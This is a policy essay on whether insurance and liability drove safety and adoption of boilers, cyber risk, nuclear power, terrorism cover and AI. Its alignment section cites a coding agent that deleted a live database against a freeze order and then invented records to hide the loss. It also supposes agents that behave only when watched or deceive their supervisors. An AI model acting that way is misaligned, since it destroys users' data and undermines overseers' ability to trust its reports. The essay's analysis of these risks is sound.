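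The law then created much of the demand. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposed their personal information. Customers who learned of a breach could sue, and insurers began covering the lawsuits, as Schwarcz and Wolff recount. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute put the average breached firm's legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying people. The market grew after lawsuits became more likely, which is good evidence of a link between liability and insurance.

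American officials hoped the insurers would then make computers safer. The Department of Homeland Security held a meeting in October 2012 on how to help the market grow. The theory, much like today's argument for AI, was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, give discounts to firms that used them, and revise their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could.

Schwarcz and Wolff find that this mostly did not happen. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires instead of examining their systems. A firm could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore based the premium on revenue and industry.

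A firm that improved its security earned no discount from such an insurer, but it still had other reasons to spend the money. Trout and colleagues report that among businesses with cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of losses in the average breach. On a $1 million loss, the firm would pay $720,000 itself. So even if cyber insurance may have added little incentive to be careful, it can't have removed most of the incentive firms already had.

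Competition helps explain why insurers' checks were light. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that many insurers kept using questionnaires because they feared anything more intrusive would upset clients. An insurer that demanded a week of testing could lose the customer to one that sent a form. Schwarcz and Wolff also write that the lawyers insurers provide after a breach sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were missing, because the people suing could use the record. The insurer then loses information it needs to set better requirements.

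In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose far more than insurers had expected. Insurers realized how little they understood the risk, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

### Did cyber insurers improve after the ransomware losses?

Cyber insurers have become stricter. Trout and colleagues say that insurers now agree on minimum controls, such as multi-factor authentication, and have more consistent plans for responding to attacks. Partnerships with cloud providers also let them insure smaller customers profitably. In 2021 large insurers set up CyberAcuView, a company to analyse their combined data. That was almost two decades after California's breach law, close to the twenty years the market is usually said to have taken to mature.

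Riedenstein goes further and credits insurers' caution in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard practice in the industry. That is hard to reconcile with Trout and colleagues' account, in which earlier minimum requirements might have spread such controls sooner and reduced the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. If the controls had been standard among insured firms by then, there would have been fewer losses for earlier requirements to prevent. Software companies and governments were also urging people to use these controls, so insurers deserve only part of the credit.

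The Institute for Law & AI says that cyber underwriters assess a client's security extensively before accepting it. Schwarcz and Wolff would reply that a long questionnaire is extensive but unreliable. Each could be right about different customers, since an insurer has more reason to investigate a bank that wants $100 million of cover than a shop that wants $1 million.

The stricter requirements may not last. Insurers could insist on them after the ransomware losses because customers had few cheaper alternatives. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters lose some of their power to demand good security when insurers are competing hard for business, and want reinsurers and regulators to keep minimum security requirements in place when prices fall.

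Schwarcz and Wolff explain convincingly why insurers had weak tools, but they have no comparison group of similar firms without insurance, so they can't measure how many breaches insurance prevented or caused. Most attacks went unreported, so it is hard even to tell whether harm per computer rose or fell. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

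Estimates of the total damage don't help much. Trout and colleagues put cyber premiums at about $16 billion a year worldwide and total cyber losses in the tens of trillions of dollars, and say that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of losses. These figures can't all describe the same year, because even 1% of $10 trillion is $100 billion, more than six times what insurers collected. The insured share is probably small, but the size of the uninsured loss is unknown.

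Pooled data could have improved matters sooner. In Trout and colleagues' best example, American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers began combining confidential claims to find out why patients were dying. Doctors who followed the resulting advice got premium cuts of 15% to 25%, and deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. New monitoring devices spread in the same period, so the project doesn't explain the whole fall. But the insurers did reward a specific safety practice, which cyber insurers seldom managed to do. Surgery was common long before the project began, so the example isn't evidence that insurers help technologies spread.

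### Why boiler insurers inspected while cyber insurers sent forms

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Trout, offers a possible explanation for the difference. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer prevents more harm than customers cause by being less careful once insured. Whether it does depends partly on how the insurance market is structured. For frontier AI, Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, because it would not have to compete for customers by scrutinising them less.

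Lack of competition may help explain why boiler insurers spent so much on inspection, but it can't be the whole explanation. Hartford had no American competitor for its first 17 years, so customers couldn't switch to a less demanding boiler insurer. But by the time Fitch wrote, thirteen companies were selling boiler insurance, and inspection still took about half of the premiums.

Customers also valued the boiler inspection itself, because it could save the plant and the people in it. It could also meet a legal requirement. California accepted an insurer's inspection in place of the state's own if the inspector had passed an exam, so a factory owner who chose an insurer that didn't inspect would still have had to satisfy the state. Cyber insurers' questionnaires seldom had any such use.

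Boilers are also easier to inspect than software. An engineer can find a cracked plate, and a boiler that passes inspection will probably still be sound a few months later. Software changes constantly, and attackers look for whatever the inspector missed. AI agents also change constantly, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that many AI failures are accidents rather than attacks. They think insurers could model self-driving car crashes fairly well, because crashes are visible and common enough to count.

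AI may also be harder for insurers to handle than cyber risk. Most cyber cover is now sold in separate policies, so an insurer can build a specialist team. AI losses are spread across many kinds of policy, so a single team may not see enough of them. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about sharing data on AI, because publishing how often an agent invents facts reveals less to criminals than publishing how someone broke into a bank.

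### Did computers wait for insurance?

Businesses connected to the internet and moved their records to the cloud while cyber insurance was narrow and most losses were uninsured. If CSIS were right that an activity businesses can't insure is "effectively prohibited", firms would have avoided computers until cyber insurance matured. At the 2012 meeting, officials asked what had slowed the growth of cyber insurance. They wanted insurance to make firms protect the computers they already had, not to persuade them to buy more.

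In 2014, Eurostat asked EU firms about the obstacles to using cloud services. 19% of firms used them, and 39% of those users said the risk of a security breach limited their use. Among firms that didn't use the cloud, the most common obstacle was insufficient knowledge, cited by 42%. Firms later gave similar answers about AI: inexperienced firms mostly lacked skills, while more experienced ones worried about trust. By 2023 about 45% of EU firms used the cloud, although cyber insurance still covered only a small share of losses.

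Security worries could still have delayed the most sensitive uses. A hospital might have moved its email to the cloud in 2012 and its patient records years later. It would appear in the Eurostat figures as a cloud user from 2012, and we can't tell from those figures or the insurance data whether a better insurance policy would have led it to move the records sooner. So the history of computing is strong evidence against the broadest claim about adoption, but much weaker evidence about high-stakes uses.

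Silent cover also complicates the comparison, because early on a firm could hope that its general policy would pay for a computer failure, as most firms now hope about AI. Insurers removed cover for data from those policies in 2001 and 2004, but firms did not visibly cut back on computers. If insurers similarly withdrew cover for AI, that might slow particular projects, especially where a customer's contract requires proof of cover, without stopping general use.

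| Technology | Did assurance come before wide use? | Did use lag where cover was missing? | Did harm fall relative to use? | What else could explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | No. Thousands were in use before the first insurer opened in 1859 | No clear sign. Over 80% of British boilers had no independent inspection in 1870 | Yes on American steamboats, before boiler insurance, and in Britain after about 1870. Unknown for American factories | Stronger steel, better pumps, liability law and federal rules |
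| Electrical goods | Yes. UL opened in 1894, when few homes had electricity | Unknown. Farms lagged because they lacked power lines | Unknown without a rate of fires per appliance | Cheaper power, wiring rules and better products |
| Cars | No. About 22 million vehicles came before compulsory insurance, and far more before crash ratings | Hard to test, because drivers could buy cover | Yes, by about 86% before the first IIHS crash ratings. Rollovers became less deadly afterwards | Better roads, seat belts and federal standards |
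| Computers and the cloud | No. Firms depended on computers before cyber insurance matured | Not in general use. Unknown for the most sensitive uses | Unknown, because most incidents went unreported | Better built-in security and changes in attackers' methods |

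## What happened when governments backed insurance that private insurers would not provide alone?

Nuclear power is the best-documented exception to the pattern set by boilers, cars and computers, which all came into wide use without waiting for insurers. In the 1950s American companies told Congress that they would not build reactors unless it limited their liability for accidents.

### Why the nuclear industry wanted a limit

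Congress first allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954. Insurers had no experience with reactors and offered at most $65 million of liability cover per plant, about four times the most any American industrial plant had been able to buy before. In 1957 the government's Brookhaven laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage, more than a hundred times the cover on offer.

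Green (1973), in *Nuclear Power*, quotes the chairman of the utility Commonwealth Edison, who saw no sound basis on which "we can risk our solvency". General Electric, one of the two main reactor suppliers, told Congress that it would leave the business without a new law. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. The act required each large plant to carry as much insurance as it could buy, then $60 million, and the government would pay the next $500 million. Victims could recover at most the combined $560 million, which was 8% of Brookhaven's worst-case estimate of property damage.

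The threat to leave may have been partly a bargaining position. Green, a government lawyer who worked on the 1954 law, recalls a tacit understanding not to raise the liability problem until the law had passed, for fear of alarming the public. He adds that many of the same companies took on extremely hazardous government contracts without comparable protection. He thinks they could insist on protection for nuclear power because Congress badly wanted private firms to develop it.

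### How the layers work now

Congress meant the government's promise to last ten years, but it has extended the act five times, most recently until 2065. In 1975, Congress began replacing the federal money with an industry pool. The table uses current amounts from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, under a policy that the plant's owner buys | $500 million per site |
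| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, but only after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Another 5%, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No set amount or source of money |

A single-reactor site pays about $1.1 million a year for the first layer, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay nothing into the pool until an accident happens, and then at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims could wait more than six years for all the money. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, and victims don't have to prove fault.

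The total may not be enough. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

### What happened to reactor orders

If liability had been the main obstacle, reactor orders should have risen soon after 1957. The figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* and include a few reactors the government ordered.

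| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders per year | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–56, before the act | 5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 1957–64 | 17 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 1965–74 | 224 | 22.4 | 16 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 3.3 | 37 |
| 1979–2003, from the year of Three Mile Island | 0 | 0 | 71 |

The increase over the first eight years was small. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes a seven-year gap in large domestic orders that ended in 1962, when the government offered new funding. Even then, most American utilities would buy reactors only with "financial sweeteners". Capping liability had not made reactors profitable. The cap may still have been necessary for the boom that began in 1965, since General Electric might really have left without it, but nobody can know that.

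Orders then collapsed while the cap was still in place. Utilities ordered 28 reactors in 1974 and only four in 1975. In late 1974 they postponed about half of all nuclear projects because their finances were worsening and forecasts of electricity demand had fallen, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurance worked well. Cover was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, and insurers advanced money for living expenses to people who left. They eventually paid about $71 million, around half of the $140 million available in the first layer of cover.

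American utilities ordered no reactors from 1979 to 2003, even though they had good insurance cover and learned to run their plants better. Their reactors produced 58% of their maximum possible output in 1979 and 88% in 2003. The number of reactors in operation still rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished some of the plants they had already ordered.

Cost and weak demand had stopped most orders before the accident, and public distrust may also have discouraged orders afterward. The figures don't show how much each factor contributed, but they do show that being able to insure a technology isn't enough to make firms buy it.

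### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't have to buy insurance against the largest accidents. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year when the cap was around $10 billion. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would equal only about 1% of the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant.

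The office warns that its $600,000 estimate is imprecise. Its published example, a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, works out to an average of $15,000 a year. Either the estimate includes other accidents or one of the numbers is wrong.

Other estimates are much higher. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used insurers' premiums for smaller accidents to estimate that full cover would cost up to $33 million per reactor a year. A later correction cut this to about a tenth. Anthony Heyes, who co-wrote the correction, admitted in the magazine Regulation (2002) that both results were unreliable because they assume insurers know how likely a catastrophe is.

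Even a subsidy that is small on average could have changed utilities' decisions. The cap protected them from a rare loss that would have bankrupted them, and a company may care far more about avoiding bankruptcy than about $600,000 a year.

### Did the cap make reactors less safe?

Heyes argues that a company has less reason to prevent a disaster if it pays for only part of the damage. It would still lose its plant and its reputation, but those losses could be far smaller than the harm to the public.

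Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A liability cap set well above what the company owns, combined with compulsory insurance, should give it more reason to be careful than unlimited liability it could never meet. Insurers also send specialist engineers to inspect reactors. Because a single pool sells the liability cover and owners must buy it, an owner can't switch to a less demanding insurer.

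Reactor owners watch one another too. Members of the industry's mutual property insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO went to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Owners also have a stake in one another's safety through the industry pool, since each could owe $158 million for each of its reactors after an accident at another owner's plant.

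This is a good answer to the claim that capped liability must make firms careless, but it is hard to credit the 1957 act with these benefits, because the industry did not found INPO until 1979, in response to Three Mile Island. Trout, who now works for AIUC, also attributes INPO's success partly to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation. An AI insurance scheme that copied the cap without the inspectors and the regulator would be much harder to justify.

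### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American business policies usually covered terrorism at no separate charge. After the attacks, insurers withdrew much of that cover. Trout and colleagues write that its collapse "froze construction and grounded aviation". The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests, though if the claim were right, it would be the clearest example of lost insurance stopping an activity.

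The US government closed the country's airspace within hours of the September 11 attacks and let airlines resume flights two days later. Insurers then gave airlines a week's notice that they would sharply cut cover for damage on the ground from war and terrorism. Airlines might well have had to stop flying, because their lenders and regulators required the cover. But Congress let the federal government supply it before the notice ran out, and European governments also provided cover. The episode shows that governments believed losing the insurance would stop aviation.

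The best-known figure for construction comes from a 2002 survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry lobby group. The group counted $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states that owners had delayed or cancelled for lack of terrorism cover. Some of those projects probably depended on insurance, because commercial lenders often insist on it. But the group was campaigning for federal help, and the total was less than a tenth of what Americans spent each year on private non-residential building. The economy had also been in recession in 2001, and fewer companies wanted new offices.

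In 2005 the Congressional Budget Office found that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of November 2002 had had little measurable effect on office construction, construction jobs or bank lending for commercial building. If a lack of insurance had halted construction, the act should have restarted it.

CSIS gives a more recent example. Insurers withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, and shipowners avoided the strait. But Iran was attacking ships with missiles, drones and mines, so many owners would have stayed away even with full insurance. It is again hard to tell whether the danger or the loss of cover kept them away.

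TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the largest losses. Under the terms in force since 2020, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its yearly premiums from the relevant policies, and the Treasury then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury would pay the remaining $400 million.

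The government charges nothing in advance for this promise, although it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues regard TRIA as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. An insurer with free protection has less reason to avoid covering too many towers in one district, or to charge more for a building with poor security. It is harder to establish how much behaviour changed, because the Treasury certified no attacks in the programme's first two decades and there are no claims to compare.

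Britain set up its scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after Provisional IRA bombings in the City of London drove reinsurers out of the terrorism market. Pool Re is a mutual that insurers pay to take on their terrorism risk, and it pays the government for a guarantee in case its own money runs out. Charging for the guarantee reduces the subsidy, but it rewards safer buildings only if the price reflects how safe each one is. In 2018 Pool Re began covering physical damage from cyber terrorism, which set a precedent for extending a public backstop to a digital threat.

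### China's guidelines

China's government is using insurance to promote new technologies, whereas American and British politicians acted after insurers had withdrawn. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026) reported on 2 March that four government agencies had set out 20 measures in six areas. According to a translation by the consultancy Trivium China (2026), the country will develop dedicated insurance for AI, computer chips, quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and several other fields.

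CSIS reports that the guidelines also call for a national system of risk reserves and name three regions for the first trials: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. It contrasts this with American insurers' exclusions and says Chinese companies don't face the same restrictions on cover.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the guidelines make Chinese firms use more AI. CSIS cites growth of about 44% in technology insurance premiums, compared with 7.4% for insurance as a whole, but that growth was in 2025, before the guidelines existed, and covers many technologies besides AI. Premiums also don't show whether a factory bought a policy in order to install an AI system or had already installed one. A better test would compare how quickly AI use grows in the trial regions and elsewhere, before and after the new policies go on sale. That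 comparison would still need care, because the three regions include much of China's technology industry.

### What a backstop for AI might look like

Trout and colleagues propose insuring AI in layers, as is done for nuclear power. According to CSIS's summary, private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of a catastrophe, an industry-funded pool would cover losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would provide coverage above that.

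For AI, CSIS favours the nuclear scheme's structure over TRIA's, because the industry would lose a lot of its own money before taxpayers paid anything. It wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but introduce it in stages, once a national database of AI incidents gives some idea of the likely losses. Under the nuclear scheme, Congress has promised only to consider more help if the pool runs out, although CSIS describes the government as backing both private layers. A firm federal guarantee for AI would therefore go further than the nuclear scheme.

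A backstop could make insurance considerably cheaper. In the earlier example, an insurer of 1,000 retailers that relied on one AI model charged $70,000 per policy, mostly to pay for a reserve of nearly $1 billion against a defect with a 2% yearly chance. Suppose an industry pool took over everything above $500 million and charged its expected cost. The insurer would then need half the reserve, and the price would fall to about $45,000:

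- $25,000 to pay investors for the reserve
- $10,000 for the insurer's expected claims
- $10,000 for the pool's expected claims

If the pool charged nothing, the price would fall to $35,000, but the extra saving would be a subsidy. Either way, the model would be just as likely to fail, and the pool's members would have to pay up to $500 million if it did. The insurer would also have less reason to charge more to retailers that all depend on the same model. Cheaper cover might therefore encourage deployment while increasing the losses that hit many retailers at once.

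A promise to cover AI disasters is worth money to developers from the day Congress makes it. CSIS says the backstop will cost nothing if private insurers manage without it, because it will never pay out. Heyes rejected the same argument about nuclear power. He wrote that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, it would be helping him financially whether or not he crashed.

### Why AI is not like a reactor

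The nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known sites, and one federal agency oversees them. CSIS points out that AI has none of these features. Losses from one faulty model would fall on thousands of businesses that share no site, operator or regulator.

This makes it hard to decide who should pay into the pool. If three developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $6.7 billion, more than forty times what a reactor's owner could owe for an accident at another owner's reactor. Spreading the cost over 20,000 deployers would reduce each share to $1 million, but a retailer would then pay for failures at companies it knows nothing about. Deployers could hardly inspect one another as reactor owners do. Developers could inspect one another, but they are competitors with secrets to protect.

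Trout's 2024 paper proposes a rule that would avoid part of this problem. The developer alone would be liable to outsiders for a catastrophe, whether or not it was at fault, up to a fixed limit, and would have to carry insurance for that liability. Victims would know whom to claim against, and deployers would no longer fear being sued for a disaster that began in someone else's model. But a deployer that could prevent the harm, for example by restricting its agent, would have less reason to do so.

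The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe. A release of radiation has a location and a time, whereas a faulty model might cause small losses at thousands of firms over several months. CSIS recommends that Congress specify in advance what kind of model failure and how large a total loss would qualify, and which official would decide. It cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The two sides settled in January 2024.

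Even a well-drafted law might do little for the retailer with the refund agent. Price-Anderson pays for harm to the public, not for damage to the power plant. Regulators require each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate property insurance for that damage. Refunds the agent wrongly gives are the retailer's own loss, much like damage to the plant. A scheme closely modeled on Price-Anderson would pay customers whose bank details the agent leaked, but the retailer would need separate insurance for the wrongful refunds.

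## Do insurance and customer demand make firms invest more in alignment?

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Customers can see some alignment failures, which gives companies a commercial reason to fix them. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover the loss. A retailer whose refund agent ignored the $200 approval limit would find the payments in its accounts and could change vendors.

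The retailer may not notice other failures. For example, an agent might follow the rules only when somebody seems to be checking, which the retailer could not easily detect. The retailer would also lose nothing from harm to outsiders, such as the attack on a hospital mentioned earlier.

| Failure | Would the buyer notice? | Who bears most of the loss | Work that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
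| Wrong answers | Usually | The buyer and its customers | Training for accuracy, checks on output |
| Leaked data | Often, though perhaps months later | The buyer's customers, then the buyer | Defences against hidden instructions, limits on access |
| An agent exceeds its instructions | Yes, if the action shows up in accounts or logs | The buyer | Training to follow instructions, tighter permissions |
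| An agent deceives the people supervising it | Perhaps never | Anyone the agent's actions affect | Tests for deception, research into a model's internal workings |
| Rare catastrophic behaviour | Not before it happens | Mostly outsiders | Tests for dangerous abilities, ways to control a model nobody fully trusts |

Customers have reason to pay for work that reduces wrong answers, leaks and disobedience by AI agents, and some of that work is alignment work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a developer whose models stopped inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so competition already pushes developers to solve that problem.

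Much depends on whether fixing visible faults also prevents hidden ones. Training an agent to obey the retailer's refund policy might make it more reliable generally, or might only teach it to avoid the mistakes that testers catch. The retailer would be equally pleased with both results, so the developer would gain no extra business from it by finding out which had happened.

### A safety project that the developer turns down

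Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm to outsiders. A $200 million project would cut the chance to 0.5% for one year, after which the developer releases a new model and has to start the work again. On average the project prevents $500 million of harm, so society should want it.

The developer can pay at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt. It is judgment-proof for the rest, meaning the law can't make it pay. The project therefore saves it only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, so the developer declines it.

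Now suppose the law limits the developer's liability to $60 billion and requires insurance for the whole amount. The project cuts the insurer's expected claims from $600 million a year to $300 million. If the insurer can see the improvement and passes on the saving, the premium falls by about $300 million and the developer has a net gain of $100 million.

| Arrangement | What the project saves the developer | Decision |
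|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and the developer can pay $20bn | $100m | Decline |
| $60bn of cover, and the premium reflects the whole improvement | $300m | Go ahead |
| $60bn of cover, and the insurer credits half of the improvement | $150m | Decline |
| $60bn of cover, and the premium ignores the project | Nothing | Decline |
| $20bn of cover on top of the developer's own $20bn | $200m | Break even |

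The project pays for itself only if the insurer credits at least two-thirds of the improvement. That is a demanding condition, because nobody can observe a model for a century to see whether it causes one disaster or none. The example also assumes that victims would win in court. If they had only an even chance of proving their case, the saving would fall to $150 million and the developer would again decline the project.

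Finding $60 billion of cover would be harder still. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that any one company can assemble at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually nothing for catastrophes above $50 billion. An industry pool or a government would have to supply much of the money.

It would also be expensive. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting a $60 billion reserve at risk, as in the earlier example of a shared model, the reserve alone would cost $3 billion a year. The project would barely reduce that cost, because the insurer needs the reserve whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 0.5%, so the premium would fall only from about $3.6 billion to $3.3 billion. The developer would still gain from the project, but it could gain much more by persuading legislators to lower the requirement.

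### Are the big developers judgment-proof?

In his 2024 paper, Trout based his case for compulsory insurance heavily on developers' inability to pay. By December 2025, when he was working for AIUC, he had changed his mind about how much this mattered.

According to the later analysis, a $20 billion claim would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not pay it. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because they might have been able to raise the money from investors.

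Those figures date from mid-2025, when the analysis valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company's share offering alone came to about $81 billion. A $20 billion claim would probably no longer ruin Anthropic, but the $100 billion harm in the example still might. The concern that firms are judgment-proof now applies to larger disasters and smaller companies.

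Trout also suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. This intuition is weak evidence, but it raises a fair doubt about the example, which assumes that the developer acts by calculating expected losses.

### When insurance makes firms more careful

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* starts from an ideal firm that has no insurance, knows its risks and pays for all the harm it causes. Trout then asks what makes real firms less careful than this ideal firm, because insurance can help only where such a problem exists.

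When a product's faults hurt its customers, insurers have little to correct, because buyers already punish the firm. But outsiders harmed by the product can't switch to a safer one, since they never bought it. People also tend to treat the very small chance of a catastrophe as zero. So Trout expects insurance to do the most good for rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders.

Research on pollution gives some support to the idea that insurance makes firms invest more in safety. Firms insured against frequent, minor pollution sometimes behaved worse, or at best slightly better. But Trout finds that insurance appears to have reduced harm from catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. However, storage tanks are much easier to inspect than AI models, and engineers already know what makes tanks leak.

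Trout finds several reasons why AI developers may neglect rare disasters:

- **The race for customers.** OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Work on a disaster that may never come wins few sales, and a start-up may fear falling behind more than it fears a lawsuit.
- **Research that rivals can copy.** If a $200 million method would save each of five developers $60 million, none would pay for it alone. One insurer covering all five would save $300 million.
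- **A shared reputation.** After Three Mile Island, every American reactor owner suffered for one owner's accident. An AI developer that cuts corners would likewise put its rivals' business at risk as well as its own.
- **Overconfidence.** The company that builds the most powerful system first may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

An insurer has less reason to share these weaknesses, because it cares about how much it will have to pay, not which developer wins the race. Trout argues that developers neglect safety, citing a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This result is suggestive, but researchers in most fields would like more research, and the survey did not measure what companies spend.

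Trout expects insurers to add most in cases of catastrophic harm to outsiders, and least for small and medium-sized losses from products. AI insurance today mostly covers those smaller losses, and ordinary policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. If Trout is right, the current market can grow a great deal without doing much about the failures in the last two rows of the table.

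Even a well-designed scheme would favour some kinds of alignment research over others. Trout expects insurers to support tests for dangerous abilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy agents and possibly interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They would have no reason to fund an entirely new way of building AI that didn't apply to their customers' existing products. Researchers who think today's methods can't be made safe would still need other funding.

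Liability insurance did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point, but thinks insurers owned by their customers do better. Insurers also struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. They had not priced in the attacks of September 2001 or the long closures of the Covid pandemic, though Trout says governments and markets did not foresee them either.

### How insurance can make a developer less careful

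Suppose the same reduction in risk cost only $80 million. An uninsured developer that could lose $20 billion would pay for it, because the project would cut its expected losses by $100 million. If the developer were fully insured and its premium were the same with or without the project, it would save nothing by doing the work. This is moral hazard, and it makes badly priced insurance worse than no insurance in this case.

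Insurers usually respond with a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays. The deductible would have to be $16 billion to make the $80 million project worthwhile again. Few developers would accept a deductible that large, which would leave them with most of the risk they had bought insurance to avoid.

A developer could also meet an insurance requirement by setting up its own insurer, known as a captive. A pure captive, which covers only its parent company, can ensure there is money for victims, but no outsider sets the price, and the people inspecting the developer work for it. Trout therefore wants any insurance mandate to bar pure captives. But if several developers jointly owned an insurer, known as a mutual, each would want to know how the others behaved because it would have to help pay for their accidents.

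Insurers can also cut their costs without preventing any harm. Suppose $50 million of legal work, such as keeping damaging test results out of writing, halved the victims' chance of winning. The insurer's expected claims would fall by $300 million a year, the same reduction as from the $200 million safety project. The legal work would cost $150 million less, but it would leave the model as dangerous as before.

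Trout calls helping clients avoid liability instead of preventing harm the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail. Research on employment insurance found that insurers concentrated on coaching employers to avoid lawsuits rather than to treat their staff better, and some cyber insurers' lawyers have discouraged written findings after a breach. The suggested remedy is strict liability. Victims would not have to prove fault, so the lack of a written record of a failed test would protect a firm less, and engineers who make the system safer would look like better value to insurers than lawyers.

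Strict liability would not remove the problem entirely, because victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm. This could be difficult if a criminal had used several models. The developer might then have an incentive to keep poor records of what its model did.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic can claim

OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is much smaller than the sums in the example. Cutting a yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% would save an insurer providing that much cover only $1.5 million a year on average. The insurer would have little reason to study or reward a $200 million safety project.

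OpenAI's insurance, reportedly limited to $300 million, also looks small against ordinary lawsuits. Anthropic settled a copyright suit for $1.5 billion, five times that limit. Trout and colleagues think wrongful-death suits over AI could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. At $20 million each, fifteen settlements would use up OpenAI's cover.

The Financial Times reported in *Insurers balk at multibillion-dollar claims faced by OpenAI and Anthropic* (October 2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims, and that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. A company that pays its own claims has a reason to prevent them. But copyright claims mostly encourage developers to choose training data carefully, and wrongful-death claims encourage them to handle vulnerable users better. Neither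 kind of claim gives developers much reason to study whether their models deceive their testers.

### If safer systems mean more use

Suppose firms use AI agents for 100,000 tasks a year and 1,000 of those tasks fail. Developers then halve the failure rate, and the reassured firms triple their use. Now 1,500 of 300,000 tasks fail. Each task is less likely to fail, but if the average failure does the same harm as before, total harm has risen by half.

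Reported incidents have followed a similar pattern. In AIUC's analysis, published in the report by Trout and colleagues, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew about four and a half times each year. Over the two years, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, but the number of incidents quadrupled. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also find that the worst incidents have become more serious, going from a chatbot's invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths.

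The safety improvements may still have reduced the number of failures. If use would have tripled without them, halving the failure rate prevented 1,500 failures. Halving the rate increases total failures only if the improvements themselves make use more than twice what it would have been without them. The extra tasks also have benefits, which may well outweigh 500 more mistaken refunds. The extra tasks would be much harder to justify if each carried a small chance of catastrophe.

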